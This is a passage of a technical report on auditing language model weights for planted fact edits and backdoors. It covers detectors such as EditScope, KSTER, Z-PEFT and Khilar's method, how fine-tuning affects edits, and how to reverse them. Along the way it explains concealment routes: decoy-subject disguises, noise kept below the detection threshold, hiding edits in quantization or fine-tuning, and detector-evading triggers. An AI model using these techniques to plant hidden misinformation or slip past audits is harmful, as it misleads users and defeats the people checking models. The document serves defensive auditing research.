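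EditScope, which identifies the planted object from the edited weights without a reference copy, did very well on ROME edits in a single matrix. Youssef and colleagues also tested it on methods that spread each edit across six matrices (MEND) or five (MEMIT and AlphaEdit). The table shows the percentage of cases in which it identified the planted object.

| Editing method and model | Familiar relations | New relations |
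|---|---|---|
| MEND, GPT-2 XL | 99.5 | 99.2 |
| MEND, GPT-J | 99.7 | 99.5 |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 91.2 | 83.4 |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 66.2 | 61.2 |
| AlphaEdit, GPT-2 XL | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2.8 | 0.1 |

Dividing the edit among matrices can't be the main obstacle, since MEND changes the most matrices and is the easiest to read. This is clearest in the two results on GPT-2 XL. The results for MEMIT are harder to interpret because the two models differ so much. Youssef and colleagues think better training settings might improve the figure for Mistral.

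EditScope relies on the planted object standing out strongly in the edited weights. Youssef and colleagues think it fails on AlphaEdit because that method overfits less, making the new object less prominent than ROME and MEMIT do. This fits their finding that reversing an AlphaEdit edit works best after removing hundreds or even thousands of singular components, compared with at most fifteen for ROME.

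That explanation fits less well with the near-certainty that Gupta and colleagues measured for facts edited with AlphaEdit in GPT-2 XL. A model that confident has surely overfitted to the new object, at least on prompts about the edited subject. Another possible explanation is that AlphaEdit confines its changes to directions that ordinary inputs hardly use. The planted object could then be very prominent for the edited subject but nearly absent for any other input, including the five meaningless tokens EditScope uses as a prompt. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

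AlphaEdit edits are much easier to read with the original weights. KSTER, which matches the weight difference to a list of names, found at least 93% of the subjects in batches of 10 to 100 AlphaEdit edits. The edit doesn't need to stand out from the rest of the matrix, because subtracting the original weights removes the rest. An auditor who lacks the original weights and finds nothing with EditScope therefore can't rule out AlphaEdit. The editor also doesn't have to sacrifice edit quality for this concealment, since AlphaEdit is a public method that people choose for the quality of its edits.

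### Edits that point to the wrong subject

KSTER assumes that the rows of the weight difference reflect the edited subject's key k. This is true of ROME's update, but other changes can have the same effect on k while their rows point in other directions.

In the toy edit from the first section, a simpler change with a first row of (1, 1) produced the same output for the key (1, 1) as ROME's change did. If an auditor multiplies this simpler row by C, as KSTER does, the result is (4, 1). A subject whose key points in that direction would score a perfect 1, while the true subject would score only 0.86. The simpler change disturbs the existing store more than ROME's does, as would any departure from ROME's solution.

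Sun and colleagues developed a disguise that uses this freedom to make an update point to unrelated subjects, or decoys. They tested four levels of disguise on batches of 100 edits to Llama 3 8B, using about 2,000 candidate names from CounterFact. The mean rank of the true subjects would be 50.5 if KSTER ranked all 100 at the top, and about 1,000 if it ranked names at random.

The table also gives efficacy, which here counts only answers that exactly match the planted object, a stricter measure than the usual CounterFact score. The last figure in each group is the percentage of questions about the decoys that the edited model still answered correctly.

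| Disguise | MEMIT: mean rank / efficacy / decoy facts | AlphaEdit: mean rank / efficacy / decoy facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51 / 95 / 51 | 51 / 94 / 52 |
| Weakest | 149 / 98 / 51 | 150 / 99 / 51 |
| Second | 206 / 96 / 43 | 235 / 100 / 42 |
| Third | 394 / 96 / 36 | 399 / 100 / 22 |
| Strongest | 634 / 91 / 23 | 614 / 46 / 13 |

The third level is probably the most useful to someone hiding edits, because it moves the true subjects far down the list and nearly all the edits still work. At the strongest level, more than half of the AlphaEdit edits fail, although the results vary greatly between runs.

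The weakest level looks easy to defeat. The researchers measured a mean rank of almost exactly 150.5 for the true subjects, which is what they would have if the 100 decoys took the first hundred places and the true subjects took the next hundred. An auditor who expects 100 edits and reads the first 200 names might therefore find most of the true subjects.

Even at the third level, KSTER ranks the true subjects much higher than chance would. Their mean rank is 394, so at least half of them must be among the first 788 names. This could help an auditor with a list of 2,000 names, but not an auditor with 10 million, because the same fraction of that list would be nearly 4 million names.

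The disguise also worked less well on zsRE, where MEMIT's efficacy had already fallen to 59% when the mean rank of the true subjects was only 176.

The disguise is much weaker for single edits. At the strongest level Sun and colleagues tried on ROME edits, the true subject fell only from first place to an average of 17th on CounterFact and 30th on zsRE. Nearly all the edits still worked. These averages come from only five runs and vary a lot, but an auditor could easily check the first hundred names by hand. An attacker who plants one falsehood, as in PoisonGPT, would gain little from this disguise if the auditor had the original weights and a list containing the subject.

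### What a disguise leaves visible

The disguise also hides edits from an auditor who compares the two models' outputs instead of their weights, at least when the auditor puts every candidate into the same generic sentence. Without a disguise, this simple comparison found 66% of the subjects in batches of 100 MEMIT edits on CounterFact. It found 3% at the third level of disguise and none at the strongest level.

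Random guessing would have found about 5%. Scores below that suggest the comparison systematically picks the wrong names, presumably because the disguise changes the model's predictions about the decoys more than its predictions about the true subjects.

More specific questions should still work, because a disguised edit is useless unless it produces the planted answer. With 2,000 names and 1,000 prompts, the auditor would have to ask each model two million short questions, which is feasible for a model of this size. Many answers about the decoys would have changed too, so the auditor would have to separate planted answers from side effects.

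The side effects are useful evidence. At the third level, the share of correct answers about the decoys fell from 51% to 36% with MEMIT and from 52% to 22% with AlphaEdit. If KSTER names a footballer as the edited subject, the model should confidently give one new answer about him after an ordinary edit, but after a disguised edit it may make scattered mistakes that nobody would have wanted to plant. If the model makes such mistakes about many of the names at the top of the list, the auditor has good reason to suspect a disguise.

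The weight difference alone can't justify that suspicion. Sun and colleagues prove that every disguised update is identical to some ordinary update with different keys and output shifts. They also prove that nobody can recover more about the true keys from the difference without knowing the intended shifts. They argue that learning those shifts would require already knowing the edited facts.

The proofs concern only what an auditor can learn from the weight difference, so the disguise is weaker than this makes it sound. An auditor with both models can also run them, and their answers may show which kind of edit somebody made, because an ordinary edit with the same weight difference would have different intended effects.

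The disguise also leaves the column direction of a single ROME edit unchanged. A rank-one difference is a column u times a row vᵀ, so its effect on the subject's key k is u multiplied by the number vᵀk. For that effect to equal the required shift r, u must point along r, whatever the row is. By the same argument, when the number of edits in a batch equals the rank of the difference, the columns must span the same space as the required shifts.

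The planted object should therefore remain as readable from the columns as before. This is a prediction from the algebra, since Sun and colleagues measured only how well their disguise hides subjects. To look for the object, an auditor could try the approach that Petrowitsch and colleagues used for backdoors, which translates column directions into words from the model's vocabulary.

The disguise doesn't hide the change itself, either. The difference is still low-rank, it affects the same matrices, and its rank still indicates the number of edits.

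### Edits under random noise

Random noise violates a different assumption, that the weight difference contains only the edit. If somebody adds a small random number to every weight, the difference no longer has low rank, and its singular values no longer drop sharply after those produced by the edits.

Random matrix theory gives the strength at which a low-rank change becomes visible again. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, prove that the largest singular values of a noisy matrix respond to such a change only above a certain threshold. Below the threshold, they settle where they would have been with noise alone. For independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation s in a matrix with n rows and m columns, the general formula gives

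threshold = s(nm)^¼

An MLP projection matrix in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 rows and 14,336 columns, so the threshold is about 87.5s. The strength of a rank-one edit is its only nonzero singular value, which equals its norm.

The noise alone has singular values up to s(√n + √m), or about 184s. An edit with less than half that strength can be visible because some of the noise happens to lie along the edit's directions and adds to it. The next table shows the same theory's predictions for edits of different strengths. A cosine of 1 in the last column would mean that the strongest component of the noisy difference matches the edit's row direction exactly.

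| Strength of the edit | Largest singular value of the difference | Cosine with the edit's row direction |
|---|---|---|
| 50s | 184s | about 0 |
| 100s | 185s | 0.41 |
| 150s | 209s | 0.73 |
| 200s | 245s | 0.84 |
| 300s | 330s | 0.93 |

An edit just above the threshold can therefore be detectable but hard to interpret. At 100s, the largest singular value rises by less than 1%. The auditor may still notice this increase, because 59 million entries give a very precise estimate of s. But the recovered row points mostly in the wrong direction, so matching it to a name would be unreliable.

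These figures are theoretical. The theorem describes very large matrices and assumes that the edit's directions are unrelated to the noise. If somebody shaped the noise around the edit, the threshold would no longer apply.

### The cost of enough noise

The norm of the noise as a whole is s√(nm), or about 7,663s, which is 87.5 times the strength of an edit at the threshold. Hiding an edit from the singular values therefore requires a total change at least 87.5 times as large as the edit. An auditor who finds a change of that size in a supposedly exact copy has strong evidence that the copy is not exact, even without finding the edit.

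The noise also affects every input. For a key of length ‖k‖, it moves the matrix's output by about s√n‖k‖, or 64s‖k‖ here. An edit at the threshold moves the output for its own subject by at most 87.5s‖k‖. So noise just strong enough to hide the edit moves the output for every key by at least 73% as much as the edit does for a subject's key of the same length.

A random shift probably does much less damage than an equally large shift towards a chosen answer, because it doesn't favour any particular word. But an editor who uses this much noise gives up one of the main advantages of knowledge editing, which is that it leaves the rest of the model almost untouched.

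The theorem also suggests that some edits are hard to find without reference weights because the original matrix hides them much as noise would. The threshold depends on the singular values of the matrix the edit is added to, so the same edit may stand out in one model and disappear in another. This could explain why the strongest component of an edited matrix nearly matched the ROME update in GPT-2 XL but not in Llama 3. Trained weights aren't random noise, so this is only an analogy, but subtracting the reference weights clearly helps because it removes the very large matrix that hides the edit.

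### Testing a named subject

An auditor can find weaker edits by testing particular subjects. The singular values show the strongest direction anywhere in the matrix, and with 14,336 columns, noise will produce some strong directions by chance. To test a subject, the auditor checks only the direction of the row that an edit of that subject would produce, chosen before looking at the difference. Noise is very unlikely to be unusually strong in that direction.

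For each candidate, the auditor computes the expected row kᵀC⁻¹ from the reference model, scales it to length one and multiplies the weight difference by it. With only noise, the result has a length of about 64s, with a standard deviation of about 0.7s. An edit of strength 25s along that row raises the length to about √(64² + 25²) = 68.7s, more than six standard deviations above the noise-only length. The singular values wouldn't reveal this edit, because its strength is well below the threshold of 87.5s. It should stand out here even on a list of 10 million names, where a few ordinary names will exceed five standard deviations by chance.

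The calculation assumes that the auditor has the exact row. A generic sentence gives only an approximate key, and multiplying by C⁻¹ can magnify the error. If the cosine between the expected and true rows is 0.8, an edit of strength 25s has the same effect as a perfectly matched edit of strength 20s. The result would then be about four standard deviations above normal, which is enough to detect the edit when testing a few hundred names but not when testing millions.

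An auditor who suspects one exact claim can do better still by planting that claim in a copy of the reference model, scaling the resulting weight difference to norm one and using it as a template. The auditor then multiplies the template by the suspect difference entry by entry and adds up the products. Noise alone gives this sum a standard deviation of s, so a perfectly matched edit of strength 5s would shift it by five standard deviations. The match won't be perfect, since two attempts to plant the same claim may not produce the same column. The test also covers only the claim the auditor suspects.

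These tests could work against disguised edits only if the auditor knew how the disguise had altered the rows. An attacker who combined a disguise with noise would make the true subject harder to find than with either alone, but the model would still give wrong answers about the decoys, and there would still be a large change throughout the matrix.

### Quantized copies

Noise in the weights often has a harmless cause. People routinely publish quantized copies of popular models, which store each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16 so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Quantization rounds each weight to the nearest value that the smaller number of bits can represent, so an auditor who subtracts the original weights will find small differences throughout the model even if nobody has tampered with it.

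If neighbouring grid values are a distance q apart, the rounding errors are spread roughly evenly between −q/2 and q/2, with a standard deviation of q/√12. The table applies the threshold to a 4,096 by 14,336 matrix, assuming that all the weights lie between −0.08 and 0.08, the grid is evenly spaced, and the rounding errors behave as independent noise.

| Bits per weight | Grid spacing | Standard deviation of the error | Threshold for a visible edit |
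|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.00063 | 0.00018 | 0.016 |
| 4 | 0.0107 | 0.0031 | 0.27 |

Going from 8 bits to 4 makes the grid 17 times as coarse, so an edit has to be 17 times as strong to show up in the singular values. An edit that is obvious in an 8-bit copy could be invisible in a 4-bit copy of the same model. Real quantization tools usually choose a separate grid for each small block of weights, which makes the errors smaller than in this example, but a coarser grid still hides stronger edits.

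Rounding errors are easier to deal with than deliberate noise because the auditor can often reproduce them. If the publisher names the quantization tool and its settings, the auditor can quantize the reference weights the same way and compare the result with the published weights. If the process is deterministic and nobody has changed the model, the two should match exactly.

Even a very weak edit would spoil the match. In the 4-bit example, an edit at the threshold of 0.27 changes a typical entry by about 0.00002, far less than the grid spacing. But some weights lie so close to the boundary between two grid values that this change makes them round differently. If the grid is unchanged, this should happen to about 120,000 of the 59 million entries. The auditor would know that somebody had changed the matrix, although the pattern of differences might be too noisy to interpret.

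Some quantization methods use sample text to adjust the rounding. Without the same text, the auditor can't reproduce their output exactly, so a mismatch is weak evidence of an edit. The auditor can still check whether the differences look like rounding. Simple rounding moves a weight by at most half the grid spacing, unless the weight lies beyond the end of the grid. Gaussian noise has no such limit, and noise added after quantization would move the values off the grid.

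A publisher who offers a 4-bit copy has disclosed that its weights differ from the original, so differences of the size quantization produces are not suspicious. The same differences need another explanation if the publisher says the file contains the original 16-bit weights. The publisher may have converted a quantized model back to 16 bits, which an auditor can recognise because each block of weights will still contain only a few distinct values.

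## When the edit is mixed with ordinary fine-tuning

Youssef and colleagues describe a publisher who advertises a language model as better at summarizing news articles. The publisher has fine-tuned it on a large news collection, and it may well summarize better, but it also contains edits that promote a political view or spread misinformation. People who test its summarization will be satisfied. An auditor who subtracts the public base model's weights will find differences throughout the model, as expected from the advertised fine-tuning.

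### Two changes in one difference

Suppose fine-tuning adds F to a matrix W in the base model, and the edit adds E. The suspect model contains W + F + E, so subtracting W leaves F + E. The auditor would have to subtract W + F to isolate the edit, but W + F is the fine-tuned matrix without the edit, and the publisher never released it.

In the toy edit from the first section, E had the rows (0.4, 1.6) and (0, 0). If fine-tuning added (0.1, −0.2) and (0.3, 0.1), the auditor sees a weight difference with rows (0.5, 1.4) and (0.3, 0.1). The auditor can't tell from these four numbers which part came from fine-tuning. The rank doesn't help either, because the difference has rank two with or without the edit.

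An edit above a certain strength would stand out from random noise, and it might also stand out from weak training changes. But fine-tuning isn't random, so a strong component in the weight difference may be one that almost any fine-tuning of that base model would produce. When Khilar ranked tokens by how strongly a weight difference acts on them, two unrelated clean versions of the same model gave similar rankings.

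How much of the edit remains depends on whether it was made before or after fine-tuning. A publisher who fine-tunes first and edits last leaves the edit at full strength. If somebody edits a base model and an unsuspecting company later fine-tunes it, the company's training may weaken or remove the edit.

### What later fine-tuning does to an edit

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) edited models, fine-tuned them on questions unrelated to the edits, and then tested the edits again. They did this for 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The table shows the success rate, in per cent, for batches of 100 zsRE edits.

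| Model and method | After editing | After training a LoRA adapter | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 88.8 | 98.0 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 98.5 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 80.0 | 58.4 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 97.2 | 67.8 | 18.0 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 86.0 | 76.3 | 22.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.3 | 58.0 | 21.8 |

Training an adapter weakened the edits in all six cases, but more than half still worked. Full fine-tuning was much less predictable, hardly affecting the edits in GPT-J but leaving only about a fifth of them working in Llama 2. The share that survived may be even lower, because many zsRE edits plant the true answer, and an unedited model would get some of those right anyway.

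Results were similar for larger batches. With 1,000 AlphaEdit edits in Llama 2, success fell from 93.23% to 50.45% after adapter training and to 24.36% after full fine-tuning. With 1,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-2 XL, success rose from 77.85% to 81.22% after full fine-tuning.

Some of the paper's other figures are less trustworthy. Its results for 1,000 MEMIT edits in Llama 2 are identical to the last digit for zsRE and CounterFact, so at least one set is presumably a copying mistake. Cheng and colleagues also introduce the edit flip ratio, the share of successful edits that later fail, and report a ratio of 22% for 10,000 MEMIT edits in GPT-J on CounterFact. But 99.1% of those edits worked before adapter training and 94.3% worked afterwards, so training can have broken at most about 6%. The flip ratio may be based on a different definition of success from the other two percentages.

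The training data also affects how many edits survive. In five of six comparisons, fewer survived training on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, than on commonsense questions. In GPT-J, for example, the success rate for 100 MEMIT edits was 76% after HotpotQA and 90% after the commonsense questions. A news collection is also full of facts, so it might well weaken an earlier edit faster than the table suggests.

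In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) tested single ROME edits, which are closer to what PoisonGPT contained. They planted 50 false facts in GPT-2 XL, one at a time, and compared them with 100 facts already in the model. They removed any training text that shared important words with the facts, then fine-tuned the model in four ways. About 80% of the original facts survived editing, and fine-tuning hardly changed that share, but the edited facts faded faster.

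ROME edits survived worst when the training data was web pages, film reviews or instructions, but they survived better than edits made with any other method when the data was 3,000 short factual statements written in the same form as the edits. Wen and Zhang suspect that ROME ties a fact to that form, so training on other kinds of text disturbs it more. They report similar results for instruction training on Llama 3 8B.

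An auditor therefore can't assume that later fine-tuning has removed an edit, or that it has left the edit unchanged. A fact planted in a base model could survive in one company's fine-tuned version and disappear from another's.

### When the planted answer fades

Fine-tuning can remove the planted answer without restoring the original one. Wen and Zhang edited GPT-2 XL to output "Apple" as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5, then fine-tuned the model on web pages. The table shows its two most likely answers at several stages. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

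| Stage | Most likely answer | Second |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Microsoft (0.26) | Nokia (0.20) |
| After the edit | Apple (0.99) | Nokia (0.004) |
| After 0.4 epochs | Apple (0.30) | Intel (0.18) |
| After 0.8 epochs | Intel (0.18) | Apple (0.13) |
| After 2 epochs | Intel (0.25) | Nokia (0.15) |

Microsoft never returned to the top three. On average over the 50 edits, the original answer also stayed unlikely, and the model usually switched to a different answer of the same kind. In a similar example from Cheng and colleagues, an edit changed the engraver Laurent Cars's workplace from Paris to Philadelphia, and fine-tuning then changed it to London.

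Their scores on CounterFact support the same conclusion. Before editing, Llama 2 preferred the planted object to the true one for 20% of the statements. After 100 AlphaEdit edits and full fine-tuning, it did so for 48%. If fine-tuning had restored the original knowledge, the figure should have fallen back towards 20%. Because 48% is close to chance, it looks more like the model can no longer distinguish the true object from the planted one.

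This makes an audit harder in two ways. First, an auditor can no longer tell what the editor planted from an answer such as "Intel". Second, the planted answer's unusually high probability drops while it is still the model's top answer. After 0.4 epochs, "Apple" still ranked first, but its probability was 0.30, close to what the original model gave Microsoft. The classifier that recognises edited facts by their high confidence would probably struggle to detect such an edit.

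Fine-tuning occasionally has the opposite effect and makes a failed edit work. After a batch of edits, one model gave "United States" as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue instead of the planted "English". After fine-tuning, it answered "English". Cheng and colleagues think that another edit in the batch had been suppressing that answer and that fine-tuning erased the other edit. They found such cases by reading examples, so it's unclear how common this is. The explanation wouldn't apply to an edit made on its own, because there would be no other edit to suppress it.

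### Edits that stay in the weights without showing

Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned only some of the layers in Llama 2 after AlphaEdit edits. When they trained only the layers that the edits had not touched, which left the edited matrices unchanged, edit success still fell from 96% to 72% for 100 edits and from 100% to 60% for 1,000.

This probably happens because an edit responds to a particular key, which depends on all the earlier layers. If training changes those layers, the subject's name produces a somewhat different key, and the edited matrix no longer produces the full shift. In the toy edit, the row (0.4, 1.6) shifts the output by 2 for the key (1, 1). If training moves the key to (1, 0.5), the shift falls to 1.2.

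This fits what Wen and Zhang found when they trained selected layers of GPT-2 XL. Single edits faded most when they trained the five layers around the edited one. When they trained only the layers after the 40th of 48, edited facts survived as well as original ones did, because the layers that produce the key hadn't changed.

It may also explain why AlphaEdit edits fade faster than MEMIT edits. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit stores facts in directions that don't affect the training loss, so fine-tuning can overwrite them without penalty. That explanation seems incomplete, because plain gradient descent changes a matrix only along directions that its training inputs use, and should leave unused directions mostly intact. But an AlphaEdit edit depends entirely on the part of the subject's key that lies in those unused directions. If that part is small, even a slight change in the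 key could remove most of it.

Cheng and colleagues draw a doubtful conclusion from the same experiment, that training only some layers removes more edits than training all of them. Their figures for training all layers of Llama 2, 98% and 90.55%, match the ones they report elsewhere for GPT-2 XL. Their main results for Llama 2 are between 48% and 66%. By those figures, training all layers would remove at least as many edits as training only the edited layers.

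An auditor can more safely conclude that a model can stop giving a planted answer while the matrix that produced it still contains the whole edit. The model would then pass behavioural tests, but a comparison of weights could still find the edit if the later training did not change that matrix.

### Backdoor detectors for fine-tuned weights

Most research on finding hidden changes in fine-tuned models is about backdoors rather than edited facts. Backdoors may also survive later training better than edited facts do. Khilar fine-tuned 17 backdoored models on clean data for one epoch, and the trigger still worked 99% of the time. Youssef and colleagues also report that backdoors planted with BadEdit, an editing method designed to plant them, survive fine-tuning.

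Khilar scores each token to identify a word in the trigger. The score is the length of the vector produced by multiplying the token's usual input to a layer of the base model by the weight difference. Comparing these scores with those from clean fine-tuned versions can change the ranking. Suppose one token scores 3.0 where clean versions average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and another scores 5.0 where they average 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first token is far more suspicious despite its lower raw score, because it is ten standard deviations above the clean average and the second is only 0.4 above.

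When the rule was fixed in advance, the top token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted. These were in two models with about 360 million weights each. The method needs five clean versions, but they don't have to come from the suspect's task, so an auditor of a popular base model could train them without knowing much about the suspect.

The false-alarm rate is much less certain. A version of the test that checks only whether a backdoor exists flagged two of six clean models, because their publisher had in effect used a lower learning rate than the auditor's. After Khilar rescaled the differences, it flagged none of the six. Six models are too few to establish a low rate, since a test that flags 39% of clean models would still flag none of six about 5% of the time.

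It is also unclear whether the method works on larger models, since the main results only cover models with up to half a billion weights. In a model with 1.5 billion, an uncorrected version of the score ranked the trigger token between 370th and 666th, and Khilar didn't run the corrected version. The method also fails when an attacker trains the backdoor to avoid this score. In a small test with two such triggers, it detected neither, and both backdoors worked as well as before.

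*Watch the Weights* monitors the model while people use it, by looking for activations that align with the strongest directions of the weight difference. According to Khilar, it flags 56% to 100% of prompts that trigger a backdoor, with false alarms on at most 1% of prompts. It can only detect behaviour that appears in the prompts used to calibrate it, so an auditor looking for one planted fact would need a prompt about that fact.

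### Detectors for adapters

Publishers often release an adapter as a separate file, which users add to their own copy of the base model. *Z-PEFT* (Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to recognise backdoored adapters from their singular values. For each attention head (one of the parallel units inside an attention module), the classifier uses the eight largest singular values and several measures of how concentrated they are. The researchers expected a backdoor to produce a more concentrated change than ordinary training.

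They report AUROC, the probability that a random backdoored adapter scores higher than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. Most of the tests used adapters for Llama 2 7B.

| Test | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Kinds of backdoor seen in training | 0.999 |
| One of four kinds left out of training | 0.91 to 0.99 |
| Backdoors from the Alpaca set left out | 0.64 |
| Adapters made with AdaLoRA left out | 0.26 |

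The detector is very good at recognising kinds of backdoor it has seen and usually good at recognising closely related ones. The last result is for AdaLoRA, which varies the rank from matrix to matrix. Here the detector did worse than guessing, mostly rating clean adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones.

Pitzalis and colleagues don't give a false-alarm rate that an auditor could use. For their accuracy figures, they set the threshold using the number of backdoored adapters in the test, which an auditor wouldn't know in practice. If half of the test adapters were backdoored, the overall accuracy of 97.9% would mean the detector flagged about 2% of the clean ones. On a platform where one adapter in 1,000 had a backdoor, that rate would produce about 20 false alarms for each backdoored adapter.

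Even if both worked perfectly, Z-PEFT and Khilar's method would be of little use against the edits in earlier sections, because neither examines the matrix those edits change. ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit change the MLP projection matrix. Z-PEFT examines only the query and value matrices in attention modules, and Khilar's method examines matrices that receive the token's vector at the start of an attention or MLP module.

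### The TrojAI programme

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme called TrojAI to detect and remove backdoors in many kinds of AI models. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes weight analysis as fast and needing little compute. Weight analysis worked best on small models when analysts had reference models for comparison. It was much less effective on large, complex models, because the traces of a backdoor were no longer statistically significant. Methods that run the model and search for the trigger were arguably more successful, particularly as the test models grew.

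Z-PEFT's good results only partly contradict this. It reached an AUROC of 0.998 on adapters for Llama 2 13B, but it was tested on the same kind of backdoor it was trained on. Khilar cites another detector whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on one with 7 billion. Model size alone doesn't seem to determine whether detection works, but a good score on a small model is weak evidence that a detector will work on a large one.

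Reese and colleagues also found that models develop "natural" trojans, weaknesses that behave like backdoors although nobody planted them. For example, a model may learn to associate cows with grass because most of its training pictures of cows also show grass. A detector can therefore find a real fault in a model that nobody has attacked.

### Checking the weights against the claimed training

An auditor who can't read an edit may still be able to show that the publisher's account of the training is false. Suppose a publisher offers a version of Llama 3 8B and says that the only change is a merged LoRA adapter of rank 16 on the attention matrices. The model has 32 layers, each with four attention matrices and three MLP matrices. The claim makes three predictions:

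- The differences in the 128 attention matrices have rank 16 at most, apart from rounding.
- The 96 MLP matrices are identical to the originals.
- So is everything else, including the table of token vectors.

The auditor subtracts the original weights and finds that the attention matrices and 95 of the 96 MLP matrices are as expected. The remaining MLP matrix, a projection matrix in the sixth layer, differs from the original by a rank-one change. An adapter on the attention matrices cannot change an MLP matrix, so the publisher's description is false regardless of what the change encodes.

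A false description doesn't prove bad intent, since the publisher might have corrected an outdated fact with ROME and forgotten to mention it. The publisher might also have described the adapter carelessly, but that is less likely, because an adapter that included MLP matrices would normally change them in many layers, and with up to sixteen components instead of one. The auditor can ask the publisher about this specific change and has good reason not to use the model until the publisher answers.

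In this case the auditor can probably read the edit too. Training didn't touch the altered matrix, so its difference contains only E, and KSTER can match it to a list of names. If the editor worked on the fine-tuned model, the adapter had already changed the keys entering that matrix, so the auditor should compute the candidates' keys, and the matrix C, with the suspect model instead of the original. The weights before the altered matrix include the adapter but not the edit, so they produce the same keys as the editor's copy did. If the edit came before the adapter, the original model gives the right keys. The auditor can try both models. However, Sun and colleagues tested KSTER only on differences that contained nothing but edits.

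How much the check can reveal depends on how narrow the publisher's claim is.

| Claimed change | What the claim predicts | A rank-one edit in one MLP matrix |
|---|---|---|
| None | No differences | Contradicts the claim, and the auditor can isolate it |
| Rank-16 adapter, attention only | No differences in MLP matrices | Contradicts the claim, and the auditor can isolate it |
| Rank-16 adapter, all matrices | Rank 16 at most in every matrix | Usually gives one matrix a rank of 17, but mixes with the adapter |
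| Full fine-tuning | Differences of any rank in every matrix | Fits the claim |

In the third case, the auditor looks for a seventeenth singular value that is clearly larger than rounding could produce. Many models store weights in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, in which numbers around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart. By the noise formula from the previous section, rounding weights of that size in an MLP projection matrix would produce singular values of up to about 0.0065. To be detected, the part of the edit that lies outside the adapter's directions has to be stronger than that. The adapter must also use its full rank, because if its training produced only ten noticeable components in that matrix, an edit would bring the total to eleven, which is still within the claimed rank.

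Singular value decomposition blends the edit with the adapter, so the seventeenth component doesn't isolate the edit even when it is visible. The auditor learns that the description is wrong and which matrix to suspect, but not which subject the edit is about.

If the publisher releases the adapter as a separate file, users can add it to a trusted copy of the base model, and any edit must then be in the adapter. The file lists the matrices it changes, so users can identify them in seconds.

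### When the publisher claims full fine-tuning

The news summarizer is the hardest case because full fine-tuning already changes every matrix at full rank, so adding a rank-one edit doesn't change the rank. The auditor can still check the publisher's claims that limit how the weights could have changed, such as which base model they used and whether they froze some layers. If the publisher says only that they trained the whole model on news, almost any set of weights fits that description.

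An auditor could borrow Khilar's idea but measure what is normal for each subject rather than each token. In the toy example, the combined difference shifts the output for the edited subject by 1.94, while training alone would shift it by only 0.41. The auditor can't observe the 0.41 directly, but could roughly estimate the usual shift for that subject from several clean versions of the same base model, fine-tuned on other news collections. Compared with that estimate, a shift of 1.94 might stand out.

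No published study appears to have tried this for edited facts, and the false-alarm rate could be high. Ordinary training on news will change the model most for the people and companies the news covers. If the collection covered an election, the candidates' names would probably score high in every audit, and an editor with political aims would be most likely to choose those names. Clean versions of the model trained on news from the same period would help, but two collections never cover the same people equally.

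The auditor can make the same comparison with answers. If five clean summarizers share the suspect's base model, and only the suspect answers differently about a politician's record, the auditor has a specific claim to investigate. The auditor doesn't need the suspect's weights for this, but does have to ask about the right politician. To test the publisher's claim that it used full fine-tuning, the auditor would need evidence about the training, such as a cryptographic record or a chance to repeat it.

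## Removing an edit without knowing its content

An auditor may be able to remove an edit without knowing its content. If the suspect model is supposed to be an exact copy of a public model, as PoisonGPT was, the simplest remedy is to replace it with the publisher's official weights.

If the advertised training can't explain how one matrix has changed, the auditor can also replace that matrix with the one from the official weights, which removes the unexplained change and keeps the training.

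Neither remedy works if the original weights no longer exist, or if the publisher fine-tuned every matrix and released only the result. More fine-tuning isn't a dependable substitute, because many edits survive it. However, researchers who tried to reverse weight edits without the original weights have often succeeded. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) describes weight edits as "difficult to revert without access to original model states", but its reversal tests used edits made through the prompt.

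### Deleting the strongest components

The method that Youssef and colleagues propose needs only the edited matrix. They split it into its singular components, delete the k strongest, and put the sum of the rest back into the model:

σₖ₊₁uₖ₊₁vₖ₊₁ᵀ + σₖ₊₂uₖ₊₂vₖ₊₂ᵀ + …

This takes no training and no guess about the edit's content, but the auditor has to know which matrix to treat and choose k.

The method works best when the edit is much stronger than the rest of the matrix. Suppose a matrix has 5 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and an edit adds 20 to the second entry. The singular values become 21 and 5, so deleting the strongest component removes the edit along with the original 1 and leaves the 5 untouched. If the edit adds only 3, the singular values are 5 and 4, and deleting the strongest component removes the original 5 and leaves the edit in place. To remove the edit, the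 auditor would have to delete both components, leaving only zeros.

### How often the original answer returns

Youssef and colleagues tested 310 single ROME edits on each of four models. In each table cell, the first figure is the percentage of prompts for which the model's next token matched the original model's, and the second is the percentage for which the model still gave the planted answer.

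| Components deleted | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87 / 7 | 32 / 61 | 5 / 95 | 32 / 63 |
| 5 | 91 / 2 | 77 / 3 | 67 / 20 | 57 / 34 |
| 10 | 94 / 2 | 78 / 3 | 77 / 9 | 63 / 27 |
| 15 | 94 / 1 | 79 / 2 | 80 / 6 | 63 / 25 |

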